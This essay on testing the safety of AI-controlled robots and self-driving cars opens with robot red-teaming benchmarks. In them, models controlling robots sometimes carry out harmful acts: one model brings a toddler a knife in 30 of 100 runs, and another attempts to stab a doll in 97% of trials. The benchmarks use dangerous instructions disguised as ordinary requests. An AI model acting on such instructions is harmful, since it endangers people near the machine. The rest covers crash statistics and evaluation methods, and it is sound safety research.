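In November 2026 DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of several hundred dangerous instructions that look like normal requests. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for the older Gemini Robotics ER 2. But as 凤凰网科技 points out, the 99.5% score is for Argon, not for Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moved the arms in the car factories.

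*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations and found a wide gap between their answers in text and their actions when controlling a simulated robot. In text, the models nearly always behaved safely. With the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers attribute much of the gap to the models misunderstanding their surroundings, which the text versions described for them. They designed the situations to expose failures and say the results are not real-world failure rates.

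RoboRisk, a benchmark from Huang's *LEASH* (2026), includes the robot's actions from the start. It has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on physical robots, and the model sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Some tasks test whether the model refuses a harmful request, while others introduce a hazard partway through or depend on something that happened earlier. Huang found generally high harm rates in six current models, including Gemini 4 Argon. Running a set of checks before each action reduced harm for all six models and largely preserved their ability to finish tasks.

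RoboHarm, which the testing group Robocurve published in September 2026, gave three models control of real robot arms and five plainly harmful instructions, such as stabbing a baby doll. 爱范儿's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attempted the harmful act in 97% of trials. MolmoAct2, a vision-language-action model, never refused, but it completed the harmful act in only 6% of trials because it lacked the skill. Lack of skill probably also explains OpenVLA's low rate of completed harm in RedVLA's multi-step scenes.

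Refusal rates also depend on the choice of tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 20% of RoboHarm's instructions, but Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, reports that 20 of the experiment's 22 refusals came from one model refusing one task. That model must have been Fable, since Astra refused only 2% and MolmoAct2 none. If Robocurve had chosen a different fifth task, Fable's refusal rate might have been zero.

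### Who decides what counts as ordinary use

On the Mercedes-Benz lines, the carmaker decides what the robot will encounter, so a trial there can nearly sample ordinary use. Elsewhere, someone has to choose the test conditions. Majumdar and colleagues picked the twelve changes for RoboART, and Choromanski and colleagues picked the 80 combinations of scene and instruction for their ordinary tests. DeepMind also built the policies, the video simulator and the model that screened the dangerous scenes. This is normal for research, but a company that sold robots would have an obvious incentive to choose scenes its robots handle well.

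The choice can change the result more than the policy does. Suppose a share *w* of kitchens have worktops at a height that upsets the policy as badly as the raised or lowered table did in the RoboART trials. The overall success rate is then

$$R = 0.65\,(1-w) + 0.10\,w$$

For the same policy, this is 54% if one kitchen in five is affected and 32% if three in five are.

Makers could estimate *w* from the cameras of robots already in people's homes. Many owners would object to sending in pictures of their kitchens, and the first buyers' homes may not resemble later buyers'. An independent testing body could collect scenes from volunteers instead. It could also publish the results for each condition separately, so a buyer with an unusually high worktop could see that the average doesn't apply to their kitchen.

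## Self-driving cars and the frequency of rare crashes

The ordinary use of self-driving taxis is better documented than that of most AI systems that move among people. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. A federal order requires it to report its crashes, and it publishes its mileage voluntarily.

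### How many miles it takes to measure a death rate

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how long such a record would have to be. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet has to drive 275 million miles without a death, in line with the rule of three. That would take a hundred test cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

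That mileage is the minimum, and it assumes the fleet never kills anyone. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 580 million. Measuring the fatality rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To get within 20% of the true rate, a fleet has to record about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human fatality rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years of test driving.

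Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't establish a car's safety before it goes on sale. Waymo has since driven nearly 275 million miles, but by running a taxi service, so the public was taking part while Waymo gathered the evidence. Data on injuries accumulate faster than data on deaths because reported injuries are about 70 times as common. Four million miles without an injury would be enough to show an injury rate below that of human drivers.

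### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares how many crashes its cars have had with how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
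| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 94 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcycle crash with injury | 44 | 8 | 82% | 64–92% |

(The expected numbers and some of the counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals allow for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human benchmark as exact.)

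The benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes and raises the injury benchmark accordingly. Without that adjustment, the estimate for human drivers would be about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

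Another objection is that driverless cars often travel empty and so have fewer people on board to hurt (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal crash reports from all US operators and found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Someone was hurt in 44% of the crashes with people on board and in 14% of those without. Empty cars explained about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between crashes of driverless and human-driven cars.

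Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags open in empty cars too. The airbag point is stronger because the airbag comparison shows the same 82% reduction without adjusting for unreported crashes.

A rough calculation combines the two objections. If Waymo's crashes had injured people as often as the crashes of occupied vehicles in Jang's data, Waymo would have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183. That is still 59% fewer than the lower benchmark of 696.

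In September 2026, Waymo said that "at least 841 people" avoided injury, a stronger claim than its data support. The figure is the difference between 1,024 and 183 crashes. Chance variation alone gives a range of about 812 to 867 crashes, and a different adjustment for unreported crashes would change the figure much more.

### An independent comparison

IIHS researchers found a smaller but still large difference. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read 736 crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Because there were so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 75%.

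The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo's own comparison shows 90% fewer injury crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the difference. The choice of area may also matter, because Teoh and colleagues used human crash rates for the whole urban area, whereas Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars mostly drive.

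A method that relies on crash reports also depends on what companies write in them. Jang had a language model make similar judgements and found that it labelled 47% of crashes with a named police agency as not worth reporting to the police. In nearly all of these, the company's account hadn't mentioned the police. Jang also cites the IIHS study, in which police were involved in 16% of the crashes that the researchers coded as not reportable. If all of those belonged in the comparison and were spread evenly among the companies, Waymo's reduction would fall from 68% to about 50%. Counting all of them is an extreme assumption, because police can attend a crash without filing a report.

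Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human drivers' cars. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Front-to-rear crashes still make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and some people suspect that driverless cars cause other drivers to hit them by braking abruptly. If they do, the effect is smaller than whatever makes other vehicles rear-end them less often.

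*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, an insurers' association, is asking for data on the frequency, severity, cause and repair cost of losses. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers generally and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models. This suggests that newer cars don't fully explain Waymo's advantage, but the study covers less than a tenth of Waymo's current mileage.

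The results also can't be extended to driving that Waymo's comparison leaves out, such as freeway driving. Freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Other companies don't publish enough mileage to calculate their crash rates. Jang avoided this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, and found that single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share for driverless cars than for human drivers. But this comparison can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often overall.

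### Why the data don't settle fatal crashes

At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports on driverless and supervised cars for 2021 to 2024. But in January 2025, a speeding car hit stopped traffic in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another vehicle. This death counts because Waymo's comparisons include crashes regardless of fault. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have at most one death over this distance about 21% of the time, and at most two about 43% of the time.

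The figure of three expected deaths is uncertain, partly because the national rate includes freeways and rural roads. The national rate also counts a death once even if two vehicles were involved, while a count of Waymo's fatal crashes includes every one involving its cars. Waymo notes that counting vehicles instead of crashes makes a large difference for crashes in general, because the United States has 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

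Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to compare its fatal crashes with those of human drivers, and it doesn't report them separately. Its record on serious injuries makes a lower death rate quite likely, assuming its serious crashes are no more likely to kill than those of human drivers.

Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the crashes came from human mistakes, so they wouldn't include situations that people handle easily and a machine gets wrong.

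### The Cruise crash

Such a situation arose in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but hit her. Its software then mistook the impact for a side collision and tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Teoh and colleagues note that the dragging probably injured her further. They say it was one of two crashes that damaged public confidence and led to the shutdown of driverless programmes.

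Cruise had driven about five million miles without a human driver by then. It estimated in its recall notice that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury would have recurred once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such crash in five million miles was between 5% and 39%. The fault could easily have gone unnoticed while the average safety record looked good, but over Waymo's present mileage it would have caused between three and 27 such crashes.

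The rate of these crashes is a product:

$$P(\text{dragging}) = P(\text{person under car}) \times P(\text{car drives on} \mid \text{person under car})$$

The first probability is tiny, so testers can learn almost nothing about the second from road miles. They could have tested the second with a dummy on a closed track, if anyone had thought to put the dummy under the car. That test would have exposed the fault, but not how often it would harm people.

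### Making rare crashes common in simulation

Importance sampling combines worst-case and typical-use testing by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur in ordinary use, then weighting the results to correct for the difference. The earlier kneeling-dummy estimate used this method.

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only if, in the same mile, the car ahead brakes hard and somebody steps out from behind it. The car ahead brakes hard in one mile in 1,000, and somebody steps out from behind it in one mile in 10,000. When both happen, the car hits the person 20% of the time. If the two events are independent, the crash rate is 0.001 × 0.0001 × 0.2, or one in 50 million miles. By RAND's formula, estimating that rate to within 20% takes 96 crashes, which means simulating about 4.8 billion ordinary miles.

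Now suppose the tester makes each event happen in half of the simulated miles. Both happen in a quarter of them, so 2,000 miles produce about 100 crashes. The weight of each crash is

$$w = \frac{0.001}{0.5}\times\frac{0.0001}{0.5} = 4\times10^{-7}$$

and the estimated crash rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{100 \times 4\times10^{-7}}{2{,}000} = 2\times10^{-8}$$

This is again one in 50 million, with a margin of about 20%, from 2,000 miles instead of 4.8 billion.

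The method becomes unreliable if the tester makes some dangerous situation rarer than it really is. If the car ahead braked hard in 99.9% of the test miles, each mile without hard braking would have a weight of 999, and a single crash in one of those miles would dominate the estimate. The tests that DNV reserves for ordinary use guard against this. If they make up half of the total, no weight can exceed 2. In the example, reserving half the tests this way would roughly double the number of runs needed.

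### Faster tests of cars and other machines

In real traffic, many drivers make choices several times a second, and the weights multiply with every choice that the simulator alters. If it altered all of them, the estimate would vary widely between sets of runs. Feng, Liu and colleagues addressed this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023) by training simulated drivers to make dangerous moves only at the few moments when such a move could matter. The rest of the traffic behaved normally and needed no correction.

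They also removed the uneventful moments from the training data. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) explains that such moments are a problem because the noise in the signal from which the software learns grows exponentially as dangerous events become rarer in the data.

Feng and colleagues then drove a real car on test tracks while feeding it simulated traffic. Their method evaluated the car between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary sampling would have.

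Researchers from the same group have since tested Autoware.Universe, a complete open-source driving system. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* that it had six of the 14 driving skills they tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. The tests also uncovered previously unknown unsafe situations, which makes them useful for finding faults. But a system this unsafe would fail almost any test, so the result is weak evidence that the tests could accurately measure the crash rate of a car that crashes less often than people do.

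DNV has applied importance sampling to adaptive cruise control and to a drone that must stay within a height range. In both cases, it took conditions that a simplified model classed as safe and used a more realistic model to look for failures among them. It used a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, to estimate the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, and the software ran more tests near that boundary, where each result was most informative. The estimates varied less than those from ordinary sampling, and DNV could set tighter upper limits on the probability of failure. The drone was harder to test because it had more variables, so DNV had to avoid relying too heavily on an imperfect estimate of the boundary.

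### When the assumed probabilities are wrong

As with the kneeling dummy, if a tester's estimate of how often a situation arises is off by some factor, the estimated crash rate will be off by the same factor. These errors multiply when a crash requires several events. If it requires five independent events and each is twice as common as assumed, the true rate is 32 times the estimate.

Assuming that events are independent can cause even larger errors. Drivers often brake hard because somebody has stepped into the road. If every pedestrian in the example makes the car ahead brake, the two events coincide once in 10,000 miles instead of once in 10 million. The true crash rate is then one in 50,000 miles, 1,000 times the estimate. The simulation would still give one in 50 million with a 20% margin of error, because the margin covers only chance variation between runs. The events in the Cruise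 crash were also dependent, since the first impact put the pedestrian in front of the second car.

In general, the error is the average mistake in the probabilities of situations that end in a crash:

$$\frac{p_{\text{true}}}{p_{\text{estimated}}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{P_{\text{true}}(s)}{P_{\text{assumed}}(s)} \;\middle|\; \text{crash}\right]$$

The average is taken over only the crashes that the simulator would produce under the assumed probabilities, so a tester can be quite wrong about harmless driving without affecting the result. Errors about dangerous situations do affect it, and those situations have the fewest observations. If a situation is missing from the simulator, the formula doesn't capture the resulting error.

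A large fleet can supply many of the missing probabilities. Waymo, for example, can measure how often pedestrians step out in front of its cars long before it can measure a death rate, because they step out far more often than the cars hit anyone. If better data arrive later, the tester can recalculate the weights without repeating the simulations, as long as the car's software hasn't changed.

### The competent and careful driver

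Regulators have taken a middle course that doesn't require them to know these probabilities. UN Regulation No. 157, which has covered automated lane-keeping systems since 2021, prohibits them from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Its guidance uses a competent and careful human driver as one benchmark for what is preventable. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar standard for self-driving cars in general.

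The UN regulation turns this idea into a calculation for a car that cuts in ahead. If the automated car is going *v* metres per second faster than the other car, it has to avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact, in seconds, is more than

$$\frac{v}{2\times 6}+0.35$$

The regulation allows the automated car 0.35 seconds to respond, followed by braking at 6 m/s². If the automated car is travelling 10 m/s faster than the car cutting in, the limit is about 1.2 seconds to collision, or a gap of about 12 metres. If the other car cuts in closer than that, the regulation doesn't require the automated car to avoid the collision.

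This standard, like a worst-case test, does not depend on how often a situation occurs. The Cruise car's behaviour would have failed it however many miles the cars had driven, because a careful driver who had just hit somebody would not drive on to find a parking space. But a car does not fail for crashes that no driver in its place could have prevented, such as a truck hitting it from behind at a red light.

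Comparing self-driving cars with sober drivers sets a stricter standard than comparing them with the average driver. According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes. Removing those deaths but keeping the miles lowers the human rate to 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles, and a fleet would need to drive about 466 million miles without a death to match it. This adjustment is crude because alcohol didn't necessarily cause every one of those crashes.

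The main weakness is that somebody has to decide what a careful driver could have done. That is fairly easy when one car cuts in, but much harder at a crowded junction. A human benchmark could also be too lenient for a machine that can sense in every direction at once. The UN's vehicle regulation forum planned to vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. The draft relies heavily on the manufacturer's safety case and on track and road tests. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the car is safe enough.

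### Proving safety or bounding the risk

Engineers would ideally prove that a machine is safe in every situation. He and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic for machines that use complex AI models in varied surroundings, and that developers should instead prove a limit on the probability of failure. If *f(s)* is 1 when the machine fails in situation *s* and 0 when it doesn't, the two goals are

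$$f(s)=0 \text{ for every } s \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{P(s)}[f(s)] < \theta$$

where θ is the highest acceptable failure rate. Their examples of failure include collisions, falls and excessive contact forces, so the argument applies to household robots too.

They favor a limit on the probability of failure partly because proofs that cover every situation require so much computation. The number of situations grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. Such proofs also tend to be too cautious. To make the mathematics manageable, engineers use simplified models that class many harmless situations as unsafe, and a robot that avoided all of them might hardly move. A limit on probability allows some failures, and developers can lower the limit as they improve the machine.

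He and colleagues are right that nobody could prove a car will never be in a crash, because other drivers can always run into it. Full proofs are still practical for simpler parts, such as a separate controller that limits a robot arm's force. The word "provable" is too strong for this method, since the proof depends on how accurate the assumed pattern of use *P(s)* is.

Testers also need a basis for setting a limit. He and colleagues mention a figure of one in a billion per flight hour for aircraft. To demonstrate that rate for a car by driving alone, a fleet would need to drive three billion hours without a failure, or 75 billion miles at 25 mph. For limits anywhere near this strict, simulation with importance sampling is probably the only practical way to estimate the failure rate before the machine goes into use.

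A limit on the average injury rate could also let a company leave a known fault in place. A car that drags a pedestrian once in 100 million miles might still stay within a reasonable limit. A regulator could require companies to fix any known fault that a careful driver would avoid, and apply the limit to the risk that remains.
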